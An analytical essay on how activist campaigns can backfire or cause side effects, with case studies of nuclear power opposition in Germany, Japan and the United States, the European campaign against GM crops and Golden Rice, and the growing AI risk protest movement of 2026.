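# Activism that caused unintended harm, and its lessons for campaigns against AI risk

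## What counts as activism causing harm, and how can anyone tell?

Activism is organised effort by members of the public to change what governments, companies or other people do. Its methods include petitions, lobbying, lawsuits, marches, boycotts, blockades and hunger strikes. Historians partly credit activists with changes that few people would now reverse, such as Britain's abolition of the slave trade in 1807. Campaigns have also done harm that their members neither wanted nor expected. Some critics, for example, hold opponents of nuclear power responsible for deaths from the coal that utilities burned instead.

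People who expect severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence are building a protest movement to get governments to slow, pause or regulate it. They can study a long record of earlier movements, but that record is easy to misread. Collecting only the campaigns that went wrong doesn't show how often campaigns go wrong, and a bad outcome that follows a campaign may have had other causes.

### Failure, backfire and side effect

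A campaign fails when nothing changes. Millions of people marched against the invasion of Iraq on 15 February 2003, and the invasion began the following month.

A campaign backfires when it leaves the problem it targets worse than it would have been without the campaign. In 1972 the British morality campaigner Mary Whitehouse pressed the BBC to drop Alice Cooper's song "School's Out". The song went to number one, and Cooper sent Whitehouse flowers to thank her for the publicity.

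A side effect is harm to something other than the target, and it can happen whether or not the campaign succeeds. American temperance campaigners won national Prohibition in 1920. Drinking fell, at least at first, but the illegal trade in alcohol made gangsters rich.

Each of these labels depends on the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the campaign. "School's Out" might have reached number one without Whitehouse's help. Cooper's flowers are evidence only of what he believed. Failure can be just as hard to identify. Insulate Britain, which blocked major roads to demand better home insulation, was unpopular and itself declared that its direct action had not achieved its goals. Yet Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, credits the blockades with greatly raising the profile of insulation. More moderate groups then gained ground and won real changes in policy,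 according to *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, a Transformer article that draws on the lab's work. If that is right, Insulate Britain misjudged the effect of its own campaign.

### Merton's five sources

Explanations of such surprises usually start with *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), in which the American sociologist Robert Merton named five sources of them.

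One source of unintended consequences is ignorance. People sometimes lack the knowledge they need because nobody has it, or because they must act before they can find out. Another is error, where people misread the situation or choose the wrong means, often by assuming that what worked last time will work again. A third is what Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest", wanting the immediate result so much that one doesn't consider what follows. Basic values can have a similar effect, because people who feel bound to act on principle may not ask what the act will lead to. Merton took his example from Max Weber's work on Protestantism, in which believers worked hard and spent little out of duty, and the wealth they accumulated eroded their austerity. Finally, a prediction can change the events it describes. Marx forecast that workers would grow steadily poorer, but socialists spread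 the message, workers organised, and their unions slowed the process.

Campaigns are probably more exposed than most organisations to two of the causes on Merton's list, immediate interests and basic values, because people join them out of urgency and conviction. But the list only explains how action can go wrong, not how often it does, so the claim that movements tend to defeat themselves needs separate evidence.

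Merton also pointed out that unanticipated consequences are not always undesirable, and that one has to show that an action produced a consequence before explaining it. Critics of activism often skip both points. To illustrate the difficulty of showing cause, Merton asked how much of the spread of organised crime anyone could fairly attribute to Prohibition.

### The causal chain

A critic who blames a campaign for harm has to show that the campaign changed a decision, that the decision changed how people behaved, and that the behaviour changed the outcome. Anyone who credits a campaign with a benefit has to show the same.

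In 2021 a Harvard team planned a trial run in northern Sweden for SCoPEx, a since-cancelled experiment on stratospheric aerosol injection, which is a proposal to cool the Earth by spraying reflective particles high into the atmosphere. Swedish environmental organisations and the Saami Council, an Indigenous body, published a letter demanding that the team cancel the project. About a month later, Harvard's advisory committee put the test on hold. Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, reviewed this case among several others and judged that public pressure was likely the key reason for the decision.

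Universities have since avoided such experiments, although there is no formal ban. Others have still run small ones. A start-up, Make Sunsets, released particles from balloons in Mexico in 2022, using less than ten grams of sulphur per flight, and an independent researcher secretly ran small tests in Britain.

The effect on the outcome is much less clear. The Swedish test would have released no particles, so stopping it prevented no direct damage. Whether the campaign did good or harm depends on where the research would have led, which nobody can yet determine. The letter's signatories feared catastrophic consequences, while supporters of the technique think it could prevent trillions of dollars a year in damage from global warming.

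In most disputes, however, the claim with the weakest support is that the campaign caused the decision. Statisticians can usually measure what people did after a government banned something, but nobody can observe what ministers would have decided without the protests. Other causes often favour the same decision at the same time. A plant that loses money may close whether or not anyone pickets it. An accident may cause both the protests and the change in policy. A governing party may adopt a demand to hold itself together or to please a coalition partner.

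In several of Harrison's cases, the effect of protest is hard to separate from other causes. More than 50 organisations eventually signed an open letter against SPICE, a British experiment in the same field as SCoPEx, and the project ended in April 2012. But its managers had already postponed it earlier on the day the letter came out, partly because they expected opposition and partly because several of its engineers had applied for a patent on a balloon. The lead scientist gave that conflict of interest as the reason for the cancellation. Sweden was able to build nuclear weapons by the late 1950s but gave up the programme in 1968. Grassroots groups opposed the bomb, but the ruling Social Democrats also thought it too expensive, doubted that a small arsenal would deter anyone, and risked splitting the party if they went ahead.

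A movement's influence can also differ from one decision to another. In Kazakhstan, then part of the Soviet Union, a movement led by the poet Olzhas Suleimenov forced the authorities to cancel 11 of the 18 nuclear tests scheduled for 1989. The test site closed two years later, and President Nazarbayev acknowledged that the protests had been key. But American diplomacy, money and technical help mattered much more than the movement in Kazakhstan's decision to give up the nuclear weapons it had inherited from the Soviet Union.

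Harrison put rough numbers on all this. The measure is the probability of a decision given the protests, minus its probability without them.

| Decision | Harrison's estimate of the difference protest made (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Specific British emissions reductions, 2019 | 40–70 |
| Halting of SCoPEx | 30–60 |
| European moratorium on genetically modified crops, late 1990s | 30–50 |
| German exit from nuclear power | 10–30 |
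| Cancellation of SPICE | 10–30 |
| Nuclear disarmament of Kazakhstan | 5–15 |
| Swedish renunciation of nuclear weapons | 1–15 |

Harrison says that these estimates are one person's judgements after a few hours' reading on each case, and discloses having taken part in AI protests. Harrison also looked for technologies that protest might have helped to restrain, which probably makes protest look more powerful than it usually is. Even in a sample chosen this way, most of the estimates fall below 50 points, so a critic who blames a movement for all the harm a policy caused is usually blaming it for too much.

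Better evidence comes from several sources. The order of events can rule out a cause. For example, the SPICE letter can't have caused the postponement that came before it. Minutes and memoirs help, although politicians have their own reasons for crediting or ignoring a protest. Researchers can also compare places that had a campaign with similar places that did not. The most convincing studies use a natural experiment, in which a chance event acts like random assignment. Rain on the day of a protest, for instance, reduces turnout in some places but not others, for reasons unrelated to local politics.

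### Adding up the harm

Suppose the critic has established all three steps. There remains the question of whether the campaign did more harm than good, and for that the following sum is enough:

Net benefit = harm avoided in the target − (share replaced × harm of the substitute) − side effects

The middle term covers displacement, where a restricted activity moves to another place, actor or product instead of ending. "Harm of the substitute" here means the harm the substitute would do if it replaced everything the campaign stopped.

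Campaigners can truthfully report that they ended an activity and still have increased total harm. Suppose they stop 100 units of an activity, each of which does 1 unit of harm, and people replace 60 of them with something twice as harmful. The campaign avoids 100 units of harm but adds 120, so total harm rises by 20, even before counting side effects.

Ignoring side effects, a campaign breaks even when the share of the stopped activity that people replace, multiplied by the substitute's harm relative to the original, equals one. The gain is canceled if people replace half of what the campaign stopped with something twice as harmful, or a tenth with something ten times as harmful. If the substitute is no worse than the original, displacement alone cannot make the result negative, even when people replace everything the campaign stopped. With side effects included, the campaign does net good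 only if their harm is smaller than the benefit left after displacement.

Whether the loss of 20 units counts as a backfire or a side effect depends on how one describes the campaign's goal, but the total is the same either way. The campaign succeeded with a side effect if the goal was to reduce the activity, and backfired if the goal was to reduce the harm.

The calculation should also account for doubt about the campaign's influence on the decision. If a campaign raised the chance of the decision by 20 percentage points, its expected share of those 20 units of harm is 4. The same discount applies to the decision's benefits, but not to harm that the campaign does directly, such as blocking a road or turning the public hostile, because that harm happens even if the campaign loses. So a campaign might add 20 percentage points to the chance of a decision worth 20 units of benefit, do 5 units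 of direct harm, and therefore do 1 unit of net harm on average.

Adding up a campaign's effects is easier than deciding how much each should count. Real campaigns trade deaths against money, or present harm against future risk, and people who weigh those things differently will reach different totals from the same facts.

### AI risk campaigns in late 2026

An AI risk campaign is organised public pressure to slow, pause or regulate advanced AI because of the severe harm it might do. Until a few years ago, people with this worry mostly worked quietly inside AI companies, governments and think tanks. PauseAI, which started in 2023 with a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, wants to halt development of the most advanced systems until developers can prove them safe, and to put them under democratic control. PauseAI US wants a global treaty to achieve this, as well as federal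 and state safeguards. PauseAI reports that it is organised in more than 15 countries, has thousands of supporters and volunteers, and has raised $600,000 since it began. Its protests have grown a lot but are still small for a protest movement. The director of its British branch, PauseAI UK, told Foot (2026, *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*) that two people came to the branch's first protest. About 300 joined a London march that PauseAI UK helped to organise in February 2026, by its account the largest protest until then solely about the risks of AI. In September, tens of thousands signed up within days after Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and warned that the technology could soon wipe out humanity. A PauseAI rally on 21 November drew around 1,000 people, according to Mills (2026, *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*).

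Stop AI, based in the San Francisco area, wants a permanent ban on superintelligence and has used civil disobedience, whereas PauseAI forbids its members to break the law. Stop AI's size is harder to establish, but its early blockades at OpenAI's offices involved a handful of people. ControlAI, a non-profit, also wants a ban on superintelligent AI, which it defines as AI more powerful than any individual, company or nation, but it works mainly on legislators. Its home page, *Superintelligent AI*, lists more than 125 supporting lawmakers in Britain and 30 in Canada, and over 400 lawmakers briefed since November 2024. ControlAI also has a mailing list of more than 200,000 people. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* estimates that over 10,000 emails from British subscribers won the campaign roughly five to ten supporters in Parliament, and that most of the others came through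 direct briefings. The Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, that would make developing such systems a crime and require the government to seek a worldwide ban. *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, from Out-Law News, notes that bills of this type very rarely become law.

A looser movement has grown up around these groups, and its members do not all want the same thing. According to PauseAI (2026), Pull the Plug, which helped organise the February march, concentrates on the harm that existing AI products do. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, which calls for an American protest on 20 October 2026, lists a nurses' union, the Women's March and the climate group Sunrise Movement among its partners. In November more than 100 people demonstrated outside Anthropic during its stock market debut to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which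 AI systems build better AI systems (IBTimes UK, *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI*, 2026). By 2 December Elliot Callender, 22, had reached the tenth day of a hunger strike at the company's headquarters. Such tactics remain unusual. Pho's *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (2026) describes a gap between how urgent AI safety advocates think the danger is and how willing they are to take drastic measures.

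## Did opposition to nuclear power cost more lives than it saved?

Germany closed its last three nuclear reactors on 15 April 2023, when coal still supplied about a quarter of its electricity. Opponents of nuclear power had campaigned for this for almost fifty years. Reactors emit almost no air pollution, while coal plants emit a lot, so whether the movement caused deaths depends on what replaced the reactors and how much the movement contributed to their closure.

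### From Wyhl to the last closures

In February 1975 wine growers, farmers and students occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, a village in south-west Germany. Police removed them, but within days more than 20,000 people retook the site, and protesters held it for months. The reactor was never built. Protests spread to other sites, and opposition to nuclear power became a founding cause of the Green party, as Deschenes recounts in *Out of phase* (2022).

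Construction continued elsewhere in Germany. The country's last new reactor started up in 1989, and nuclear plants supplied roughly a quarter of its electricity until 2011. But fallout from the 1986 Chernobyl disaster had reached much of the country and alarmed people who lived nowhere near a reactor. In 1998 the Greens entered national government with the Social Democrats. The coalition banned new reactors and negotiated an end to nuclear power by 2022.

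Angela Merkel's centre-right government later pushed the final closures back into the 2030s. Then, on 11 March 2011, a tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and caused a meltdown. An estimated 250,000 people demonstrated across Germany in the following weeks, shortly before a state election in Baden-Württemberg, where Wyhl lies. Merkel suspended the extensions almost at once and took eight older reactors offline. By the end of May the government had gone back to the 2022 deadline. Germany later kept the last three reactors running a few months longer because of the energy crisis after Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

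### What replaced the reactors

*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020) models how every large power plant would have run if the ten reactors that closed between 2011 and 2017 had stayed open. A simple comparison of German electricity before and after 2011 would mislead, because coal also became cheaper and wind and solar capacity grew quickly over the same period.

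They trained a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines the predictions of many decision trees, on about 4.5 million hourly records. The model predicted each plant's hourly output from demand, weather, running costs and the availability of other plants. The economists also predicted imports by treating each cross-border connection as a power plant. For the scenario without closures, they assumed that the shut reactors would have run at 80% of capacity, subtracted that output from demand, and used the model to estimate which other plants would have produced less.

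Hourly records for individual plants begin only in 2015, so the plant-level results for earlier years are predictions too. The model was fairly accurate on data held back from training, explaining 61% of the variation in plants' hourly output and 93% of the variation in their annual output.

By this estimate, the closures removed 53 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 53 billion kilowatt-hours, of nuclear output a year. Hard coal replaced 28.5 TWh of this, net imports 10.2 and gas 8.3. Most of the rest came from lignite, a dirtier kind of coal. The closures raised carbon dioxide emissions by 36 million tonnes a year, and the extra air pollution caused about 1,100 deaths a year. The total cost was about $12 billion a year, including $8.7 billion for the deaths, which the economists valued at $7.9 million each. Climate damage added $1.8 billion and higher running costs $1.6 billion.

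Those figures come from the working paper, which Jarvis and colleagues first circulated in 2019. In the later journal version, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) put the cost at €3 to 8 billion a year, down from the equivalent of nearly €11 billion. The journal version used data up to 2019 and allowed for faster investment in renewables. The main result was still that coal and imports replaced most of the lost output and that deaths from air pollution made up most of the cost.

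The number of deaths is less certain than what replaced the reactors. In the working paper, Jarvis and colleagues made a second estimate using pollution monitors near the plants. It valued the deaths at $4.3 billion a year, equivalent to roughly 540 people, or about half the main figure. A preprint, *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, estimates 5,800 avoidable deaths in total, which is under 500 a year if spread over 2011 to 2023. At the high end, WePlanet's *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026) estimates 24,000 deaths by March 2026, or about 1,600 a year, but WePlanet campaigns for nuclear power. For the 2010s, an estimate of 500 to 1,100 deaths a year seems reasonable. The figure should fall as Germany burns less coal.

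### Replacing 10 TWh

A large reactor produces about 10 TWh a year, enough for 1.5 million people in the European Union. Our World in Data's *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?* gives death rates per TWh, from accidents and air pollution combined, of 24.6 for coal, about 2.8 for gas, 0.04 for wind and 0.03 for nuclear. At those rates, closing such a reactor for a year would be expected to cause about 246 deaths if coal replaced it, about 28 if gas did, and fewer than one if wind did.

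| What replaces 10 TWh of nuclear output | Deaths caused by the replacement | Nuclear deaths avoided | Net change in deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 246 | 0.3 | +246 |
| Gas | 28 | 0.3 | +28 |
| Wind | 0.4 | 0.3 | about zero |

The German results are of the same order of magnitude. The working paper's main estimate of 1,100 deaths for 53 TWh works out to about 207 deaths per 10 TWh, from a mix of power sources that was mostly coal.

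On these figures, coal is about 800 times as deadly as nuclear power, so closing a reactor increases deaths if coal replaces more than about 1/800 of its output. If wind replaces all of it, the number of deaths doesn't measurably change.

Much of the argument about nuclear safety is about how many people accidents have killed. Our World in Data counts 433 deaths from Chernobyl and 2,314 from Fukushima, where the evacuation caused nearly all of them. Some projections of later cancers are much higher. In 2005 the Chernobyl Forum, a group led by United Nations agencies, expected up to 4,000 deaths among the people most exposed. But the choice of figure barely affects how nuclear power compares with gas and coal. For the amount of electricity reactors had produced by 2021, nuclear power would have had to kill about 270,000 people to match the death rate of gas, and 2.4 million to match that of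 coal. The coal figure may be too low, because it is based on European plants with good pollution controls and on older research on air pollution.

Kharecha and Hansen applied similar death rates in *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power* (2013). They assumed that fossil fuels, about 95% of them coal, would otherwise have generated all the nuclear electricity produced between 1971 and 2009. They calculated that nuclear power had prevented 1.84 million deaths worldwide, including 117,000 in Germany, and had caused about 4,900. These estimates are highly uncertain because the death rate for coal could be anywhere from a quarter of the average they used to four times that average. For Germany alone, the range is 29,000 to 470,000 deaths prevented.

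Benjamin Sovacool, an energy researcher, and colleagues objected to the analysis. Kharecha and Hansen answered that they had never presented nuclear power as the only alternative to fossil fuels, and that they had reported averages with ranges instead of picking the worst estimates for coal. Their assumption that fossil fuels would otherwise have generated the power is reasonable for the decades in question, since wind and solar supplied little electricity until the 2000s, but it gets weaker with every year after that. The figure of 1.84 million is an estimate of the deaths that reactors prevented, and it doesn't measure how many more reactors would have been built without protests.

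### Cold homes in Japan

Japan's reactors had all stopped by May 2012, fourteen months after the Fukushima accident, and power companies burned more imported coal, gas and oil to make up for the lost power. In *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021) studied the harm from the resulting rise in electricity prices, rather than from pollution. Most Japanese households use electricity for heating.

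Each region of Japan then had a single power company with regulated prices. Some regions had used no nuclear power and others had relied on it for up to 44% of their electricity, so prices rose at different times and by different amounts. Prices rose 38% in the Tokyo region and 14% in Okinawa, which had no reactors. Neidell and colleagues followed 21 large cities month by month from 2007 to 2014. They found that a 10% price rise cut household consumption by about 3% after one or two months, and that people cut back more in winter than in summer. When electricity cost more, hours below freezing also caused more deaths, mainly from heart and circulatory disease.

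They attributed 1,280 deaths in those cities between 2011 and 2014 to higher prices. The cities hold 28% of the population, and scaling the estimate to the whole country gave more than 4,500 deaths. For the accident itself, they cited 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and a projected 130 from radiation.

Their conclusion that the shutdown killed more people than the accident depends on the scaling up, because the 1,280 deaths they estimated directly are slightly fewer than the accident's 1,362. To scale up, they had to assume that people in smaller towns heat their homes and respond to prices as city dwellers do. They also appear to have counted deaths from the whole price rise, although prices went up in Okinawa too, partly because oil was expensive. On the other hand, they left out deaths from the extra air pollution.

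Most of this is hard to blame on protesters. The accident revived Japan's anti-nuclear movement, but a triple meltdown would surely have kept many reactors shut for inspection even without protests.

### What stopped American construction

The largest claims about the harm from opposing nuclear power concern reactors that were never built, many of them in the United States. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It released little radiation, but public opinion turned against nuclear power. Poberejsky and Gex (2024) estimated in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid* that without the accident, the United States would have about 200 more reactors today. They used a synthetic control, which combines data from other countries to match the United States before the accident, then treats any later difference between the two as the accident's effect.

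From this they calculated that nuclear power could have prevented 2.3 million premature deaths. They assumed that American reactors would also have become about three times as powerful and would now supply 94% of the grid's electricity. Even France, which depends on nuclear power more than any other country, gets only about 70% of its electricity from it, so the 2.3 million is better read as an upper limit.

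The industry's trouble had also started earlier. About 40% of American reactor cancellations came before Three Mile Island, according to research by Nathan Hultman and Jonathan Koomey that Poberejsky and Gex cite, and utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1974. Electricity demand had grown by about 7% a year until the oil crisis of 1973, then grew less than half as fast, so utilities no longer needed many of the plants they had planned. Plants also went over budget. The Washington Public Power Supply System's attempt to build five plants at three sites with three different reactor designs ended in one of the largest municipal bond defaults in American history.

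Cancellations during construction numbered three before the accident and 32 between 1980 and 1984. Poberejsky and Gex take this as evidence that the accident caused much of nuclear power's decline, and they may be right. But interest rates reached about 20% in the same period, which was ruinous for plants that cost billions of dollars before they earned anything.

Protest and litigation worked mainly by delaying construction, and the cost of delay depends on interest rates. Suppose a utility borrows $1 billion when construction begins and repays nothing until the plant opens. At 5% interest it owes $1.34 billion after six years and $1.80 billion after twelve, so a six-year delay costs about $460 million. At 12% it owes $1.97 billion after six years and $3.90 billion after twelve, so the same delay costs $1.9 billion. Interest rates were much higher in 1980 than in 1965, so a lawsuit that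 would have been a nuisance in 1965 could end a project in 1980. Because part of the damage came from delay and high interest rates acting together, nobody can divide the blame between them into percentages that add up to a hundred.

In a few places, opponents clearly kept a plant from operating. The Shoreham plant on Long Island was complete and had cost about $6 billion, but the county refused to take part in an evacuation plan, and the owner gave it up in 1989 before it sold any significant amount of power. Other cases suggest that protest was not decisive. France had large demonstrations too, and police killed a protester at Malville in 1977, yet the state-owned utility built more than 50 reactors. In 2017, long after the mass protests had ended, two utilities in South Carolina abandoned a pair of half-built reactors because of delays and rising costs.

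Activists were not the only opponents. Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, found that American fossil fuel companies gave more money to politicians after Chernobyl, and that members of Congress who received it then voted against nuclear power more often. In Britain, members of Parliament sponsored by miners' unions became much more likely to speak against nuclear power. In an earlier version, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, they linked the worldwide slowdown to longer construction delays in democracies. In the later paper, they gave one reason for these delays: citizens can keep protesting after a plant is approved, and regulators can change the requirements during construction.

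Makarin and colleagues date the decline from 1986 and Poberejsky and Gex date it from 1979, so adding their estimates would count some missing reactors twice. Neither date explains why orders had stopped by the late 1970s. Most likely, weak demand and rising costs ended the boom, and accidents, regulation and organised opposition then led to the cancellation of some plants already under way and discouraged a revival. No study has isolated the share due to protest and litigation, so anyone who blames American activists for millions of deaths is guessing how much of the decline they caused.

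To the extent that campaigners slowed the construction of nuclear plants, they may have made the remaining industry more dangerous. With few new plants to replace them, reactors built before Chernobyl ran past their planned retirement dates, and Makarin and colleagues found that such plants are more likely to have accidents. This effect fits the definition of a backfire better than deaths from coal do.

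### The German movement's share

The case against the German movement is stronger. The reactors were already built and cheap to run, and Jarvis and colleagues attribute the closures to political pressure after Fukushima rather than to any change in the plants' economics. At nuclear power's historical death rate, closing plants that produced 53 TWh a year saves one or two lives annually, while the resulting air pollution kills at least several hundred people.

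The movement's share of those deaths depends on how much it raised the chance of the German exit. Harrison roughly estimated that protest raised it by 10 to 30 percentage points. That makes the movement's expected share 110 to 330 deaths a year using the working paper's count, or about 50 to 160 using the lower count from pollution monitors. Someone who thinks that the exit could not have happened without the Greens, and that the Greens could not have emerged without Wyhl, would put the share much higher.

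Deaths are only part of the harm a nuclear accident does. Fukushima forced people from their homes for years, and estimates of its total cost run from $330 billion to $750 billion. Jarvis and colleagues took this into account and calculated that the exit would have paid for itself only if Germany had faced a one-in-three chance of an accident on that scale between 2011 and 2032. They also cited an estimate by Spencer Wheatley, Sovacool and Didier Sornette that the world's reactors together have a 50% chance of such an accident every 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4% of the world's reactors, so its chance over those 21 years was about 1% at most. Wheatley and colleagues warned in an earlier version of their study, *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), that the focus on nuclear risk after Fukushima could hide the much larger toll from coal.

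The closures' costs still exceed their benefits when nuclear waste is counted. Published estimates put waste and accident risk together at €1 to 4 per megawatt-hour, and multiplying them about tenfold still gave the closures a benefit of only $2 billion a year. But these figures don't determine how much a society should give up to eliminate a small chance of disaster. In a 2015 survey, 81% of Germans supported the exit from nuclear power. Some may have underestimated the harm from coal smoke, and others may have been more concerned about a meltdown.

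The best argument for the movement is that it helped wind and solar power grow. Veterans of the Wyhl campaign helped found the Öko-Institut, which in 1980 published a plan for running Germany without oil or uranium. The government of Greens and Social Democrats that negotiated the first nuclear exit also passed the Renewable Energy Act of 2000, which guaranteed high prices for wind and solar electricity. German buyers then became a large part of the world market for solar panels, which helped manufacturers expand and cut prices.

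Jarvis and colleagues tested a narrow version of this argument. After the 2011 decision, the government raised its target for renewable electricity in 2020 from 30% to 35%. Crediting the exit with all of the additional output, about 30 TWh a year, lowers its annual cost only from $12.2 billion to $10.4 billion. That calculation covers only Germany. To prevent 1,100 deaths, solar power worldwide would have to replace about 45 TWh of coal power a year, around 2% of what the world's solar panels produced in 2024. If the movement deserves credit for even that much, it may have prevented as many deaths as the closures caused.

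Crediting the anti-nuclear movement with cheap solar power requires the same proof as blaming it for deaths. The oil crises and worry about the climate also won support for renewables, and solar panels would probably have become cheap eventually without Germany's subsidies. The movement could also have won those subsidies without closing any working reactors.

Governments also chose which plants to close first. *Effects of a Coal Phase-Out on Market Dynamics* (2019) records that a German commission recommended in 2019 that the country stop burning coal by 2038. *Probabilistic Identification of Technology Tipping Points in Deeply Decarbonised Energy Systems* (2026) still gives 2038 as the mandated date, fifteen years after the last reactor closed. Many of the groups that opposed nuclear power also campaigned against coal, and a government that had closed coal plants first would have avoided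 most of the deaths. But the Greens were in office when Germany first agreed to end nuclear power, and they obtained no comparable deadline for coal.

Opposing new reactors is easier to defend than closing old ones. *Can nuclear energy contribute to the energy transition?* (2024) argues that new nuclear plants are too expensive for Germany now that wind and solar are the cheapest sources of electricity. That may well be right, but it doesn't apply to existing plants. Jarvis and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping the German reactors open longer would have required investing roughly €500 million in each. Beyond that investment, the reactors cost about $10 per megawatt-hour to run.

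### Nuclear policy in 2026

Several governments have changed their minds about nuclear power. Belgium's parliament repealed the country's phase-out law in May 2025. That month, President Trump ordered American agencies to work towards quadrupling nuclear capacity by 2050. Microsoft had already agreed to buy electricity from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island. Its owner had closed the reactor in 2019 because it was losing money, but now planned to reopen it. In Japan, the company that ran Fukushima Daiichi restarted a reactor at another plant in early 2026, its first since the accident. Taiwan, however, shut its last working reactor in May 2025.

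In January 2026, Chancellor Friedrich Merz called Germany's exit from nuclear power a serious strategic mistake. Reversing the exit would be difficult because the owners have been dismantling the reactors.

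## What did the campaign against genetically modified crops achieve, and at what cost?

Genetically modified (GM) crops are plants whose DNA scientists have altered, usually by adding genes that help the plant resist insects or survive weedkiller. American farmers began planting them on a large scale in 1996. Within three years, campaigners had helped stop new approvals across the European Union, and European farmers still grow almost no GM crops. Critics say the campaign also delayed a rice that could have saved children's lives, and that it helped the large seed companies it opposed.

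### How Europe stopped approving GM crops

In March 1996, after years of reassurance, the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with "mad cow disease". The first American GM soya reached Europe the same year. In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. Neither the disease nor the cloning involved GM food, but newspapers began to cover it much more, and with more hostility. Between 1996 and 1999 opposition to GM food rose from 46% to 65% in France, from 33% to 51% in Britain and from 51% to 81% in Greece.

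Greenpeace blocked ships carrying GM crops. Friends of the Earth leafleted shoppers and pressed supermarkets to drop GM ingredients. Iceland, a British frozen-food chain, did so in March 1998, and the other big chains had followed by spring 1999. Other activists destroyed trial plots, often secretly, to make research more expensive. Security for one British wheat trial cost an extra £180,000. Field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002, though companies would probably have cut back anyway once they had no market.

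Several governments banned GM crops that the EU had already approved. In June 1999, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg said they would block new approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing. Together they held 30 of the 87 votes in the Council of the EU, where 26 were enough to block a decision. The European Commission could still have approved crops by itself, as it had done with a GM maize in 1997 against the wishes of most governments, but it did not. The EU approved no new GM crop from October 1998 until May 2004, a halt known as a de facto moratorium because no law ordered it.

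The campaign won quickly partly because the supermarkets had little to lose. The first GM crops mainly helped farmers and offered shoppers almost nothing. A cheap GM tomato purée was an exception, and it sold well in Britain until the shops withdrew it. The campaign also had allies in power, since Green parties were in the French, German and Italian governments by 1999. Under EU rules, campaigners needed to persuade only a few governments. Harrison gave protest more credit for the moratorium than for Germany's exit from nuclear power.

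There is little evidence that the moratorium prevented any harm to health. A 2016 review by the US National Academies of Sciences found no sign that approved GM foods were riskier to eat than conventional ones. There is a better case that the moratorium protected wildlife. While commercial planting was on hold, the British government paid for large farm trials of GM crops that tolerate weedkiller. The GM beet and oilseed rape fields had fewer weeds and insects than conventional fields, which meant less food for birds, although GM maize was better for wildlife than conventional maize.

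*Genetically modified crops support climate change mitigation* (Kovak, Blaustein-Rejto and Qaim, 2022) estimated that wide use of GM crops in Europe would cut emissions by 33 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, close to the amount that the German nuclear closures added. Most of the saving would come from higher yields, which would reduce the pressure to clear land elsewhere, so the estimate depends on assumptions about world farm trade. Europe still imports GM soya to feed its livestock.

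### Golden Rice

The most serious charge against the campaign concerns vitamin A deficiency, which damages children's eyes and leaves them less able to fight infections. The Argument's *When environmentalists choose panic over progress*, an essay highly critical of Greenpeace, cites a UNICEF estimate that a third of children aged six months to five years are deficient. It also cites a World Health Organization (WHO) figure that up to 500,000 children go blind each year and about half of them die within 12 months. The WHO figure has circulated since the 1990s and is probably too high today.

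Rice plants make beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A, but not in the part of the grain that people eat. In 2000 a team led by Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer announced a rice that made it there too, using genes from a daffodil and a bacterium. It was called Golden Rice because the grain was yellow. It contained only 1.6 micrograms of beta-carotene and related pigments per gram, too little to be much use. In 2005 scientists at the seed company Syngenta replaced the daffodil gene with one from maize and got up to 37 micrograms. Public institutes could use the technology free of charge for poor farmers.

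*The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014) estimates that the delay in India led to the loss of about 1.4 million life years over a decade. The estimate includes illness and blindness as well as early death. Wesseler and Zilberman assumed the rice could have been available from the early 2000s.

They also asked why a government would turn such benefits down. Approving a crop is hard to undo, and a government that waits can still approve it later, so a cautious government should approve only when the benefits exceed the costs by some margin. They calculated that India's government, given its failure to approve, must have seen costs of at least $199 million a year. They took that sum as a measure of the opposition's power.

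The health estimate itself is moderate. *Potential impact and cost-effectiveness of Golden Rice* (Stein, Sachdev and Qaim, 2006) estimated that the rice could save India between 0.2 million and 1.4 million life years annually, depending on how many people ate it and how well their bodies used it. At the top of that range, it would save around 40,000 lives a year. Wesseler and Zilberman's total for the whole decade matches that top estimate for a single year, so it is equivalent to roughly 40,000 deaths, mostly of children. That is a terrible number, but it is far below the "millions of children" who, according to The Argument, could have avoided blindness and death worldwide.

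The calculation's weak assumptions are that the rice was ready and that opposition explains the whole delay. A version worth planting didn't exist until 2005, and breeders then had to cross it into varieties that Indian farmers grow. Nobody had asked the Indian government to approve it. The calculation attributes delay from any cause, including a plant that grows badly, to opponents.

### Was the rice ready?

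Golden Rice grew badly. Glenn Stone and Dominic Glover argued in *Disembedding grain* (2017) that activists had little to do with the delay up to that point. In field trials in 2012 and 2013 at the International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines, where the leading work was done, the rice yielded less than local varieties. Protesters tore up one trial plot in 2013, but there were others, and the developers had not yet applied for permission to sell the seed. In 2017 Indian scientists reported that in their own lines, which came from the same original plant, the inserted DNA had landed in the middle of a gene the rice needed for normal growth, so the plants were stunted, pale and low-yielding.

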